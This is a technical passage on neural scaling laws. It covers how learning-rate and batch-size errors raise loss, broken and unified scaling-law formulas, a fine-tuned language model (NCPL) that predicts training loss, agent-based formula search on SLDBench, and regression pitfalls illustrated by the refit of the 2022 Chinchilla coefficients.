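The exact theoretical shape is clearly the worst and misses the best batch size by about 75%, probably mainly because it has no free ρ. The quadratic and the cosh differ by only about 0.001 nats at a loss of 3, because most runs in the sweep are close enough to the optimum that the two curves nearly coincide.

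An error of 0.25% is about 0.007 nats at a loss of 2.7. At the larger model sizes, a learning rate that is off by a factor of two raises the loss by less than that, so a good overall fit doesn't guarantee that the formula can rank neighbouring settings. Some of the error comes from L*, which is the same for every run at a given size and budget and so doesn't affect their order. The ranking may therefore be better than the overall error suggests.

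### What a wrong setting costs

Take the Qwen3.5 model with 1.79 billion parameters, for which F is about 1.23 × 10^10 operations per token, and train it on 16.3 billion tokens. The power laws give η* ≈ 0.00090, B* ≈ 1.1 million tokens and

h = 17.9 × (1.23 × 10^10)^(−0.075) × (1.63 × 10^10)^(−0.242) ≈ 0.0106.

If the learning rate is twice the best value and the batch size is right, then u = ln 2, v = 0 and ΔL = 2 × 0.0106 × (1.25 − 1) ≈ 0.005. The last column of the table gives the share of compute that a well-tuned run could do without and still match the badly tuned one. This conversion uses the ArchSpace formula, in which the loss of well-tuned Qwen3.5 models of the best size falls towards a floor of about 1.72 roughly as C^(−0.122).

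| Settings | Extra loss (nats) | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|
| learning rate 2× too high | 0.005 | 5% |
| learning rate 4× too high | 0.024 | 19% |
| batch 2× too large, learning rate raised by √2 | 0.006 | 5% |
| batch 4× too large, learning rate doubled | 0.028 | 22% |
| batch 4× too large, learning rate unchanged | 0.033 | 25% |
| batch 4× too large, learning rate halved | 0.051 | 36% |

Setting either the learning rate or the batch size a factor of two away from its best value adds little to the loss, but a factor of four adds a substantial amount. When the batch is too large, adjusting the learning rate to it removes only about a sixth of the excess loss, because ρ is large compared with the square of the slope. With the theoretical ρ of 1/2, it would remove about a third.

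The formula is symmetric, so a learning rate four times too low also raises the loss by 0.024. This symmetry is doubtful for real training, which can diverge when the rate is too high. The fourfold figures also rely more on the assumed cosh shape than on data. For models of this depth, Wang and colleagues tested learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.002 and batches up to 2.1 million tokens. Four times the best values would be a learning rate of 0.0036 and a batch of 4.4 million tokens, both above the tested ranges.

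The twofold figures are better supported, and they agree with a separate result. Schaipp tolerates a rise in loss equivalent to training on 5% fewer tokens, which for 16.3 billion tokens is about 0.007 nats by the refitted 2022 law. By the ArchSpace formula, the loss stays within this limit from a little under half the best batch size to a little over twice it, a 4.5-fold range. Schaipp's rule of thumb from AdamW runs is a fourfold range.

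ΔL also changes which model size is best when hardware fixes the batch size. At a given compute budget, a larger model trains on fewer tokens, so its best batch is smaller and a large fixed batch is further from it. The table adds the formula's penalty for a batch of 4.2 million tokens, with the learning rate retuned, to the lowest measured Qwen3.5 losses at 10^20 operations.

| Parameters | Tokens | Lowest measured loss | Penalty for the batch | Sum |
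|---|---|---|---|---|
| 407 million | 34.2 billion | 2.783 | 0.010 | 2.793 |
| 736 million | 19.4 billion | 2.729 | 0.021 | 2.750 |
| 1.21 billion | 12.0 billion | 2.713 | 0.035 | 2.747 |
| 1.79 billion | 8.2 billion | 2.723 | 0.050 | 2.773 |

With the batch size free, the model with 1.21 billion parameters has a loss 0.016 nats lower than the one with 736 million. With the imposed batch size, their losses are nearly equal, so the best model size is smaller. A planner who chooses the model size from L* alone would miss this shift. The imposed batch size is twice the largest in the sweep, so the magnitude of the shift is uncertain, but its direction follows from B* growing with D.

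### Penalties that multiply the reducible loss

Lourie and colleagues built their formula on the idea that any reasonable settings should bring the loss down to the floor E if the model and data grow without limit. They credit this observation to Claude, Anthropic's language model. If it is right, bad settings should leave E alone and inflate only the rest, the reducible loss. With the additive form for L*, this gives

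L = E + (a_N·N^(−α) + a_D·D^(−β))·(1 + ℓᵀx + (x − x*)ᵀH(x − x*)).

Here x is the vector of settings, each on a suitable scale, such as the logarithm of the learning rate. H is the matrix of curvatures, and x* is the centre of the bowl. If the bracket equals 1.02, the settings add 2% to the reducible loss, which is 0.034 nats when the reducible loss is 1.7 and 0.015 nats when it is 0.75.

The formula covers seven settings: learning rate, batch size, two momentum settings of AdamW, warmup length, weight decay and a constant that controls how the model encodes the position of each token. A full H for seven settings has 28 separate entries. Lourie and colleagues limited its rank to three, which reduces this to 18 and lets the loss curve in at most three directions. A low-rank bowl can't slope steadily along the directions in which it is flat, so the formula includes a linear term, ℓᵀx, to provide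 that slope. With this term, the bracket can fall below one, so the formula can predict a loss below its own best-settings loss. ΔL rules this out by construction. Lourie and colleagues came to similar conclusions when they left out the linear term.

They fitted four versions, which differ in what may change with scale:

| Version | Best settings | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| static | the same at every scale | the same at every scale |
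| dynamic optima | move linearly with log N and log D | the same at every scale |
| dynamic sensitivity | the same at every scale | each direction has its own power law in N and D |
| dynamic | move with scale | changes with scale |

"Curvature" here is relative to the reducible loss, so even in the static version, where the penalty is a fixed percentage of that loss, the penalty in nats shrinks as models grow. This could explain much of why larger models were found to be easier to tune. The share of random configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose 3.6-fold between 4 million and 134 million parameters. If the reducible loss falls as N^(−0.35) when data grows in proportion, as in the refitted 2022 law, it falls by a factor of 3.4 over that range. The share of good configurations would then also rise by a factor of 3.4 if the loss curves in two directions, but by only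 1.8 if it curves in one. This is a rough check, since a margin of 0.1 bits may extend beyond the region where the quadratic holds.

The fitting procedure also differs from the ArchSpace one. Lourie and colleagues fitted the scaling law and the quadratic together, using only the runs in the bowl-shaped region. For models of 4 to 34 million parameters, these were the best 7% to 12% of runs. The formula therefore describes good runs and is of little use for predicting the loss at a learning rate ten times too high. On larger models outside the fit, all four versions did better than a scaling law that did not include the settings. Letting the optimum move helped and letting the curvature change seemed to hurt, although the ranking of the versions depended on where the regression started.

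### How the penalty changes as models grow

Both approaches predict that the penalty for a given mistake vanishes as model and data grow together without limit, but at different rates. The table covers Qwen3.5 models of the best size at each compute budget, with a learning rate of twice the best value. The last column assumes that the penalty stays the same share of the reducible loss as at 10^18 operations, as in a version with constant curvature.

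| Compute (operations) | Reducible loss | Penalty, ArchSpace formula | Penalty, constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.74 | 0.0126 | 0.0126 |
| 10^20 | 0.99 | 0.0059 | 0.0072 |
| 10^21 | 0.75 | 0.0041 | 0.0054 |

The ArchSpace penalty falls from 0.72% to 0.54% of the reducible loss over a thousandfold range of compute. Wang and colleagues fitted h without any link to the reducible loss, so such a small change in this share is some support for a multiplicative penalty. The last row lies beyond the sweep, which stopped at 10^20 operations.

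The ArchSpace and constant-share penalties differ more when only the data grows. Near the best split of compute, the reducible loss of these models falls as about F^(−0.12) and D^(−0.12). The curvature h falls as F^(−0.075) and D^(−0.242), so more data shrinks the ArchSpace penalty about twice as fast as the reducible loss, while a larger model shrinks it more slowly. If a model of fixed size trains on unlimited data, the ArchSpace penalty goes to zero, while a constant-share penalty levels off at a fixed percentage of the model term.

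The theory supports ArchSpace here, since h_Q keeps falling with D. It also gives a multiplicative rule. The minimum Q* equals 4h_Q, so bad settings multiply Q* by a factor that depends only on u and v. But Q has no term for model size, so taken literally, the theory implies that bad settings would multiply only the data term of the scaling law. That rule lies between the two published approaches.

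The longest ArchSpace runs are weak evidence in the other direction, that the formula's h falls too fast with D. From 12 billion to about 157 billion tokens, h for the Qwen3.5 model with 1.21 billion parameters falls by 46%, while the predicted reducible loss falls by only 20%. At the longer length, the predicted learning rate was nearly four times too low, which raised the loss by 0.024 nats. For an error of that size, the extrapolated h implies an increase of 0.013 nats, and an h that stays a constant share of the reducible loss implies 0.019. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single sweep with a different warmup and some seed noise.

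The approaches also differ on which directions flatten. ArchSpace uses one ρ for all scales, so the bowl gets shallower but keeps its proportions. With ρ = 1.16 and a slope of 1/2, its steepest direction is only about 2.6 times as curved as its flattest, and both learning rate and batch size still matter at 1.8 billion parameters. Lourie and colleagues estimated that the effective number of hyperparameters drops to about one by 268 million parameters, which requires some directions to flatten much faster than others. Of their four versions, only those with changing curvature can represent that, and these extrapolated poorly. The two studies also used different optimizers, mostly Muon in one and AdamW in the other, and different methods. One fitted a surface to the settings, and the other estimated the number of directions from the distribution of losses across random runs.

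## Formulas and trained predictors with many inputs

Wang and colleagues could describe four inputs with 16 coefficients because they assumed that every trend is a single power law and that the loss rises equally on both sides of the best settings. But a slope can change partway through the range, and a run can train on the same text more than once. A sweep may also compare optimizers, and a power law cannot take an optimizer's name as an input. For these cases, some researchers use a more general formula, and others train a model to predict the loss.

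### Power laws that bend

A broken neural scaling law joins several power laws with smooth bends. For one input x, such as the number of training tokens, and one bend, it is

L = E + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x^(c₁)/d)^(1/|f|))^(−f).

Far below the bend, the bracket is close to one and the excess loss falls as x^(−c₀). Far above it, c₀ is replaced by c₀ + c₁ if f is positive and by c₀ − c₁ if f is negative. The bend is centred where x^(c₁) equals d, and a smaller |f| makes it sharper. The formula has six constants, and each further bend adds three. Bryant and Liu refitted it along with other formulas, and it is the only one of their baselines that can follow a loss that falls and then rises with model size.

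As an invented example, let b = 1, c₀ = 0.1, c₁ = 0.2 and f = 0.1, with x in billions of tokens and d chosen to put the bend at 10 billion tokens. The exponent changes from 0.1 to 0.3, mostly between 3 and 30 billion tokens. At 300 billion tokens the excess loss is 0.29 nats, about half the 0.57 that the first power law alone would predict. At 1 billion tokens the bend has lowered the loss by only 0.001 nats, which is less than the seed noise in the small OpenEuroLLM models, so a sweep that stopped there would contain no usable evidence of the bend.

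*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends this formula to several inputs and describes the same limit. The paper tests the formula on small networks trained on sparse parity, a puzzle in which the answer depends on whether the number of ones among four hidden bits, out of 40, is even or odd. The loss stays flat for the first few hundred steps and then drops. With each point averaged over more than 100 seeds, the formula extrapolated well. A noiseless simulation of the fitted formula showed that it can predict the loss beyond a bend only if some of the fitted runs lie close enough to that bend.

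### The unified law with two inputs

For model size N and data D, the unified law is

L = E + 1/(1/R + 1/M), with R = Z(N, D) + Z(N) + Z(D).

Z(N) and Z(D) are bent power laws in one input, without the floor. Z(N) is the excess loss when data is unlimited, and Z(D) is the excess loss when model size is unlimited. M is a ceiling, such as the excess loss of a model that guesses at random. The whole expression is close to R when R is small compared with M, and it levels off at M when R is very large. Bryant and Liu apply the same algebraic transformation to their formula for repeated text.

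The remaining term has a single bend whose position depends on both inputs:

Z(N, D) = b·N^(−p₀)·D^(−q₀)·(1 + (N^(p₁)·D^(q₁)/d)^(1/|f|))^(−f).

This term can reproduce the coupled form exactly. Taking the data term out of the bracket gives

(a_N·N^(−α) + a_D·D^(−β))^k = a_D^k·D^(−βk)·(1 + (a_N/a_D)·N^(−α)·D^β)^k,

which is Z(N, D) with p₀ = 0, q₀ = q₁ = βk, p₁ = −αk and f = −k. The additive form is also a special case, with no bends, no ceiling and no Z(N, D).

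Z(N, D) has seven constants, and Z(N) and Z(D) have five each. Adding E and M brings the total to 19, compared with five for the additive form and six for the coupled form.

### Settings with an optimum in the middle

A learning rate can be too low or too high, so the law needs a term that rises with the learning rate. Caballero and colleagues add the term 1/(R′ + 1/M′), where R′ has the same structure as R but its own constants. If R′ shrinks as the learning rate grows, this term rises toward a ceiling of M′.

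Near the optimum, where the ceilings hardly matter, and with no bends, the excess loss can be as simple as a falling power law plus a rising one:

L − E ≈ b·N^(−p)·D^(−q)·η^(−c) + g·N^r·D^s·η^h.

Its slope in η is zero at

η* = (cb/(hg))^(1/(c+h))·N^(−(p+r)/(c+h))·D^(−(q+s)/(c+h)).

The power law for the best learning rate, which other studies fit in a separate regression, therefore follows from the loss formula. When the exponents c and h are equal, the loss around the optimum follows a cosh curve, the shape that Wang and colleagues use. Unequal exponents make one side steeper, which may match real learning-rate curves better.

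Overfitting enters through another opposing term, which drops out when every token is new.

With four inputs, R has 31 constants, 11 in Z of all four inputs and 20 in the four single-input terms. The opposing term for learning rate and batch size doubles that to 62, and E and the two ceilings bring the total to 65. If text repeats, the number of unique tokens becomes a fifth input, and the overfitting term raises the total to 158. A researcher can leave out some terms, but has to either choose which ones before fitting or test each version on held-out runs.

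### How well the unified law extrapolates

Caballero and colleagues fitted the law to smaller runs and tested its predictions on larger ones. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the logarithm of the loss, which is close to a percentage error when errors are small. The middle column is for a simpler version of the law, L = E + R, without ceilings or opposing terms.

| Language-model runs | Additive form | E + R | Unified law |
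|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 data of Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.7% | 0.44% | 0.38% |
| transformers, constant learning rate | 7.2% | 2.9% | 0.80% |
| recurrent models, constant learning rate | 3.1% | 1.9% | 0.47% |
| runs with repeated text | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.78% |

The additive form in the last row is a variant that discounts repeated tokens. The unified law had the lowest error on eight of the nine language tasks, which include benchmark scores as well as loss, and on 14 of 23 image-classification tasks.

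On the 2022 data, most of the gain comes from E + R, and the further improvement to 0.38% is about as large as the reported uncertainty in either figure. The ceiling matters more in the constant-rate runs. Caballero and colleagues also prove that a single bent power law in all the inputs, given enough bends, can approximate any smooth loss surface as closely as the full law can. The full law's lower errors must therefore come from its structure rather than greater flexibility. The comparison does not include Farseer or the plain coupled form.

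The evidence for learning rate and batch size is thinner, because Caballero and colleagues tested these inputs only on small networks. In one test they varied the learning rate, the spread of the initial weights and the number of steps on a toy dataset with ten classes. Compared with E + R fitted with the same number of constants, the opposing term reduced the error on held-out runs from 8.1% to 5.1%. On the runs used for fitting, the errors were nearly equal, at 3.5% and 3.8%. This gives some support for the structure, but errors of 5% are much too large for ranking learning rates in a language model, where the differences are often below 1%.

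### An independent test on robot models

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters to predict what a robot's cameras will show after a series of actions. They measured error as the average distance between predicted and actual image features over nine steps. They fitted four formulas to 47 checkpoints from models of up to 2 billion parameters and tested them on 33 checkpoints from models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

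| Formula | Constants | Error, real robot (×10⁻³) | Error, simulation (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E + A·C^α | 3 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| E + A·C^(α − γ ln C) | 4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| broken law in C, one bend | 6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| unified law in N and D, one bend | 19 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The best formula has one more constant than a plain power law, and this extra constant lets the slope change steadily with compute C. The unified law has 19 constants for 47 checkpoints. It beat the plain power law on the real robot but did worst of all in simulation.

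The comparison is somewhat unfair to the unified law. The other three formulas describe the lowest error at each level of compute, whereas the unified law has to predict the error of each checkpoint from its own N and D. Every model also used the same peak learning rate, 0.00005, which may have distorted the measured trend if the best rate changes with model size. But a planner also has few runs and imperfect tuning, and the extra constants did not help under those conditions.

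The fitted constants are also hard to interpret. In simulation, the fit put the bend of the broken law at 2.6 × 10^36 operations, about 27 trillion times the compute of the largest run. The measured errors curve gently, and the fit matches them using the start of a gradual bend centered far outside the data. The formula still extrapolated better than a plain power law, but the position of its bend has no physical meaning. The fitted floors also differ between formulas. For the real robot, E is 0.098 in the unified law and 0.218 in the best formula.

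### A language model as the scaling law

On logarithmic axes, a bent power law is a small neural network. Each bend is a hidden unit that switches on gradually, and the logarithm of the loss is a straight line plus a weighted sum of these units. Lourie and colleagues also tried a small neural network as a predictor. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, to predict a training run's loss from its full configuration (they call the result NCPL).

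The input is a short list of named fields:

- the project the run came from
- parameters (without embeddings), layers, attention heads and width
- training tokens and steps
- the optimizer and its own settings, such as momentum
- peak and final learning rate, schedule and warmup
- batch size, weight decay and the limit on gradient size

The language model processes the words in the usual way, but a small added network converts most of the numbers into the model's internal representation, so the model receives 0.000977 as a quantity rather than a string of digits. A final layer converts the model's last internal state into a single number.

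NCPL is trained to predict the difference between a run's loss and a baseline. Zhang and colleagues get the baseline by fitting the additive form to the best run at each N and D, separately for each project. NCPL's output therefore plays much the same role as ΔL in the ArchSpace formula, except that it can be negative and has no preset functional form.

The training data comes from the Step Law runs and from Marin, an open project for building language models, which compared many optimizers and settings on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues removed failed runs and any run whose loss was more than 0.3 nats above the best at the same N and D, leaving 5,130 runs. They set aside all 1,109 runs of models above 430 million parameters to test extrapolation. They split the rest 80/20 into training and validation sets, keeping runs with the same optimizer, N and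 D together so that no validation run had a near-duplicate in the training set.

The table gives the mean absolute error in nats on the validation and test runs. XGBoost is a standard method that combines many decision trees.

| Predictor | Marin, up to 430 million | Marin, larger | Step Law, up to 430 million | Step Law, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| additive form | 0.0566 | 0.0240 | 0.0704 | 0.0440 |
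| XGBoost | 0.0188 | 0.0325 | 0.0095 | 0.0246 |
| NCPL | 0.0109 | 0.0168 | 0.0097 | 0.0223 |
| NCPL without the additive baseline | 0.0133 | 0.1503 | 0.0208 | 0.0988 |

The additive form is a weak baseline because it predicts the same loss for every run with the same N and D, whatever the learning rate. Fitting it separately for each optimizer gives an error of 0.0211 on the larger Marin models, and NCPL's error is 20% lower. On the Step Law runs, where only four inputs vary much, XGBoost does about as well as NCPL, and a network of 135 million parameters trained from scratch does slightly better than both. The pretrained language model helps on Marin, where many settings change at once.

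The last row shows that, without the additive baseline, NCPL still predicts well within the range of its training data, but its error on larger models is six times that of the additive baseline alone on Marin and more than twice that on Step Law. Extrapolation therefore depends mostly on the additive baseline, which NCPL corrects for the settings. Errors in the baseline also carry over to NCPL. At 1.07 billion parameters, NCPL's predictions tend to be too high, partly because the baseline is too high at that size, as it is in other sweeps when N and D are both large. A coupled baseline might remove some of this error.

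### Choosing settings with NCPL

To choose settings, a planner evaluates NCPL on a grid of learning rates and batch sizes and takes the pair with the lowest predicted loss. Zhang and colleagues did this for a Step Law model with 536 million parameters trained on 28.4 billion tokens, which is larger than any model in NCPL's training set. They report that NCPL's choice was about as good as the choice from a power law that predicts the best settings. The published Step Law formula gives a learning rate of 0.0017 and a batch of 540,000 tokens for this run.

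They give exact figures for the same model at other token budgets. A gap can be slightly negative because the best loss is the minimum of a smoothed surface.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the best, NCPL | Loss above the best, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 536 million | 10 billion | −0.05% | 0.03% |
| 536 million | 20 billion | −0.12% | −0.04% |
| 536 million | 50 billion | 0.03% | 0.02% |
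| 1.07 billion | 57 billion | 0.11% | 0.15% |

Both methods come within about 0.15% of the lowest loss, or roughly 0.003 nats, so NCPL does no better than a power law with a few constants when learning rate and batch size are the only settings. NCPL also tends to choose learning rates that are too high for models far above its training range. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because it was trained on small models, which have higher optimal learning rates. The error adds little loss at 1.07 billion parameters because the loss is flat near the optimum, but it may add more at 100 billion.

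NCPL is more useful for questions that the short formulas can't address, such as how the effect of weight decay depends on the optimizer. At a weight decay of 0.4 or more, AdamW gets markedly worse while Lion, another optimizer, improves. NCPL predicted this for a held-out model with 520 million parameters, although nobody had written the interaction into a formula.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that predicts the loss partway through a run, which gives the whole loss curve. They added the fraction of training completed as an input and used up to 30 checkpoints from each run. On larger models, this version's average error was 0.036 nats for Marin and 0.042 for Step Law, against 0.039 and 0.047 for XGBoost. These errors are about twice those for the final loss.

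The training logs limit all of this because they contain no mixture-of-experts models, only two choices of training text, and only a few values of each setting. Unlike the coupled form, NCPL could predict a loss that rises with N or D. It also has no exponents that a planner could use to split a compute budget.

### The data that flexible formulas need

With many constants, quite different sets of values can fit the same runs almost equally well but predict different results for a larger run. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses those differences to choose the next run. The method keeps several of the competing fits, estimates how much each possible run would reduce uncertainty in the region the planner cares about, and weighs that against the run's cost.

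One of their test cases has ten formulas for the loss as a function of learning rate, batch size, N and D, with an average of 20 constants each, and 2,702 Step Law runs to choose from. The method starts with the runs that need the least compute, taking 2.5 per constant. That is about 50 runs for a formula with 20 constants, and would be about 160 for the full unified law with four inputs. For a model with one billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the method predicted settings in the low-loss region after using 1% of the compute of the full set of runs. However, the test replayed a finished sweep, so the method could choose only from runs that someone had already decided were worth doing.

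### Searching for the formula automatically

Symbolic regression tries many combinations of operations and constants and keeps the expressions that fit the data best. Language models can now do a similar search. The SLDAgent system changes a scaling formula and its fitting program together. It extrapolated better than established human-written formulas on the eight problems in the SLDBench benchmark.

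*SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to 30 problems. One uses the Step Law runs, with 1,528 records for fitting and 383 for testing. Meng and colleagues gave eight language-model agents the fitting data and scored their formulas on larger held-out runs. Every agent had a median R² between 0.72 and 0.75, against 0.46 for a fixed additive power law. The comparison favours the agents because the benchmark includes only problems on which the fixed law had an R² of 0.8 or less. It still shows that the agents often find a better formula than the fixed law when that law fits poorly.

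The results were much worse when the agents also had to choose which runs to pay for. The median R² fell to between 0.24 and 0.57, and almost a third of attempts either did worse than always predicting the average of the test runs or produced no score. Low spending alone was not the problem, since the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, spent a median of 4% of the cost of the full set. The agents preferred cheap runs and sometimes left gaps in the settings they covered. On a sweep that included learning rate and batch size, one agent bought 51 runs but none with a batch size of 64 or 128 at a learning rate of 0.0001. The test set contained both combinations, and its formula scored an R² of −83.

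## Running the regression and estimating its uncertainty

Fitting the additive and coupled forms requires a numerical search for the values that bring predicted losses closest to the measured ones, because the exponents enter nonlinearly and there is no direct solution. In the *(Mis)Fitting* survey, Li and colleagues found that only 28 of 51 papers described their curve fitting and only 19 came with analysis code.

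### What the regression minimises

Most fits compare the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, so they penalize relative error. An error of 0.01 nats gives a residual about twice as large at a loss of 2 as at a loss of 4.

Taking the logarithm of the excess loss, L − E, and fitting a straight line is a different and riskier procedure, because it needs a value for E in advance and magnifies the noise in the best runs. With a floor of 1.8, an error of 0.003 nats is 0.14% of the excess at a loss of 4 but 1.5% at a loss of 2. Li and colleagues found such conversions to a linear fit very common and advise against them. Leaving E out altogether is worse. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted six models from the Pythia series, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Without E, the exponent for model size was about half as large and the mean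 squared error was almost ten times higher.

The next choice is how heavily to penalise large errors. Squared error lets a few bad runs dominate. The usual alternative is the Huber loss, which for an error r and a threshold δ is

H(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise.

With δ = 0.001, a 2% error adds 39 times as much to the objective as a 0.1% error, compared with 400 times under squared error. A threshold of 0.001 on the logarithm is about 0.0025 nats at a loss of 2.5, close to the seed noise in the small OpenEuroLLM models. Many errors are larger, so the fit mostly minimises absolute error. Schaipp used 0.001 for the three-term law and 0.00001 for the additive form, which makes the objective absolute error for almost every run. Poor tuning only ever raises a loss, so absolute error suits scaling data because it limits how far one badly tuned run can pull the curve upwards.

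Li and colleagues compared four fitting objectives on three sets of runs. Changing the objective affected the fitted laws less than changing other choices did, but the best model sizes still varied widely. No objective was consistently closest to the published laws. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) report that, in their experience, fits using logarithmic errors extrapolated better than fits using raw errors, but they give no figures.

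### Bounds, starting points and optimisers

Fitting the logarithms of E, a_N and a_D keeps all three positive. Videau and colleagues also bounded the exponents, while Ajroldi and colleagues did not. If the best fit puts a coefficient exactly on a bound, the data have not determined that coefficient.

The standard optimiser is L-BFGS, which moves downhill using slopes and an estimate of curvature. It stops at the nearest low point, and these objectives can have several, so researchers run it from many starting points and keep the best result. Hoffmann and colleagues used a grid of 4,500 starting points. Ajroldi and colleagues used 2,000 for the additive form and 1,280 for the coupled form.

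A finer grid of starting points usually finds a better fit, but not always. On runs from Meta's Llama 3 report, Mlodozeniec and Frei got a lower error from 32 starts than from 3,125. Starting only from published coefficients can miss a better fit. When Li and colleagues refitted the data behind the 2022 coefficients, starting from those coefficients, the optimiser returned nearly the same values, although the full grid found a better fit.

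Differential evolution needs bounds on every coefficient but no starting point. It keeps a population of coefficient sets, proposes new ones by adding the scaled difference between two members to a third, and keeps a proposal if it lowers the error. It takes far more evaluations than a single L-BFGS run, though that hardly matters with six coefficients and a few hundred losses. Running L-BFGS from the best member then refines the answer. Neither method is guaranteed to find the lowest error.

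If the objective is squared error on the raw loss, fitting the additive form requires a search over only the two exponents. Once they are fixed, the formula is linear in E, a_N and a_D, so ordinary least squares gives those three directly. Mlodozeniec and Frei describe this method, called variable projection, and note that it does not apply to the logarithmic Huber objective.

### Leaving out runs and checking the fit

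Very short runs often deviate from the fitted curve, and researchers usually drop them. The safest approach is to set a minimum token budget or a minimum number of tokens per parameter before fitting. Dropping runs because they fit badly would hide evidence that the formula is wrong, since the additive form is known to fail in the corners of the grid.

Cross-validation tests whether extra coefficients improve predictions by fitting to part of the data and measuring the error on the rest. Barkeshli and colleagues split the reconstructed 2022 data 80/20 at random, 20 times. A small neural network and a kernel regression both nearly halved the additive form's validation error. Separate power laws in D for each model size cut the mean squared error to about a sixth, and their exponents were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. This is further evidence that the gain from data depends on model size.

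A random split leaves close neighbours of each test run in the training set, so it mainly tests interpolation. Holding out whole model sizes is closer to what a planner needs, which is to predict results at new sizes. A low fitting error is even weaker evidence that a scaling law will be useful for planning. Li and colleagues got a lower fitting error when they used a single learning rate of 0.001 for all their models than when they used the best rate at each size.

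### How the 2022 fit went wrong

The best-documented failure is the additive fit by Hoffmann and colleagues. It disagreed with their other two methods, both of which supported the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the disagreement to the regression.

They recovered the losses from a figure that showed each run as a coloured dot. The dot's position gave model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. The colour scale had 256 steps, which limited the precision to about 0.01 nats. They recovered 245 of the study's more than 400 runs, then dropped five because their losses were far higher than those of runs with similar compute. All five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter.

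They then repeated the published procedure, with the same Huber threshold of 0.001 and grid of starting points. The table shows the two sets of coefficients given earlier side by side, with standard errors for the refit. E and β differ most clearly.

| Coefficient | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit, 240 runs | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| a_N | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
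| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| a_D | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The first of two separate faults was rounding. The paper printed β as 0.28, while comments in its source files gave 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded exponent makes the data term 13%, or about 0.04 nats, too large. Besiroglu and colleagues compared the fits by log-likelihood, where higher is better. The rounded coefficients scored 562, the unrounded ones 838 and the refit 880, so rounding explains most, but not all, of the gap.

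The second fault, which one of the 2022 paper's lead authors later confirmed, was that the optimiser stopped before it reached the minimum. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them. Averaging does not move the minimum, but it divides every improvement by the number of runs, and the optimiser stops when improvements become small.

The original fits to resampled data also stopped early. They barely moved from their starting points, so they appeared to agree, and the uncertainty estimates came out too small. The 2022 paper reported that the best model size grows as compute to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the power at 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.018, which makes an 80% interval roughly 50 times wider. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow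 as the 2022 paper's would have required about 600,000 runs.

The errors changed the recommended number of training tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues put the recommendation from the original coefficients at about 70. At Chinchilla's own compute, the best split is 59 tokens per parameter with the unrounded coefficients, 93 with the rounded ones and 18 with the refit. The refit therefore agrees with the other two methods and with how Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla. It remains uncertain at larger compute, and for runs of 10^26 operations it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

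The blog *The Shape of Code* (2024) reported errors in the data extraction. However, the original team confirmed the optimiser fault, so the explanation does not rest only on the extracted points. Barkeshli and colleagues later refitted the same points and got almost identical coefficients, with a_D at 2,144 and β at 0.367. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how the 2022 guidance responds to changes in the method and also upheld it.

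### Why different coefficients fit equally well

Putting the five dropped runs back into the fit increases a_D sixfold to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650. It also raises β to 0.452 and E to 1.89. The predictions hardly change within the range of the data.

| Coefficients | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens |
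|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 2.53 | 1.92 | 1.79 |
| Refit, 240 runs | 2.53 | 1.97 | 1.88 |
| Refit, 245 runs | 2.53 | 2.01 | 1.94 |

The constant a_D is so unstable because it is the value of the data term at a single token, about ten orders of magnitude below the shortest run. A small change in the slope β therefore requires a large change in a_D to keep the curve on the data. At 50 billion tokens, raising β by 0.02 requires multiplying a_D by 1.6. The errors in β and a_D are strongly correlated and largely cancel in any prediction near the data.

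The floor trades off against the slope in the same way. Here is an invented example in which x is compute relative to the smallest run:

L = 1.8 + 1.2·x^(−0.178) and L = 1.7 + 1.292·x^(−0.155).

These curves differ by at most 0.008 nats over a thousandfold range of compute, but by 0.05 nats at a thousand times the compute of the largest run. The first curve is so flat there that closing the gap would take about 45 times as much compute.

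Mlodozeniec and Frei measured this ambiguity by fitting a floor plus one power law to ten artificial losses, generated between 10^17 and 10^21 operations with 2% noise. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, two fits whose errors differed by less than 0.12% gave estimates 74.6 times apart for the compute needed to reach the same loss. Fits with errors within 1% of the lowest predicted losses from 0.120 to 0.239 at that scale.

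That test is harsh because its 2% noise is about 20 times the seed noise in the small OpenEuroLLM models, and its artificial curve has a kink that the formula cannot represent. But its 1% margin also makes it lenient, because it leaves out many plausible curves. With ten points and three coefficients, a least-squares fit usually cannot separate curves whose squared errors differ by about 14%.

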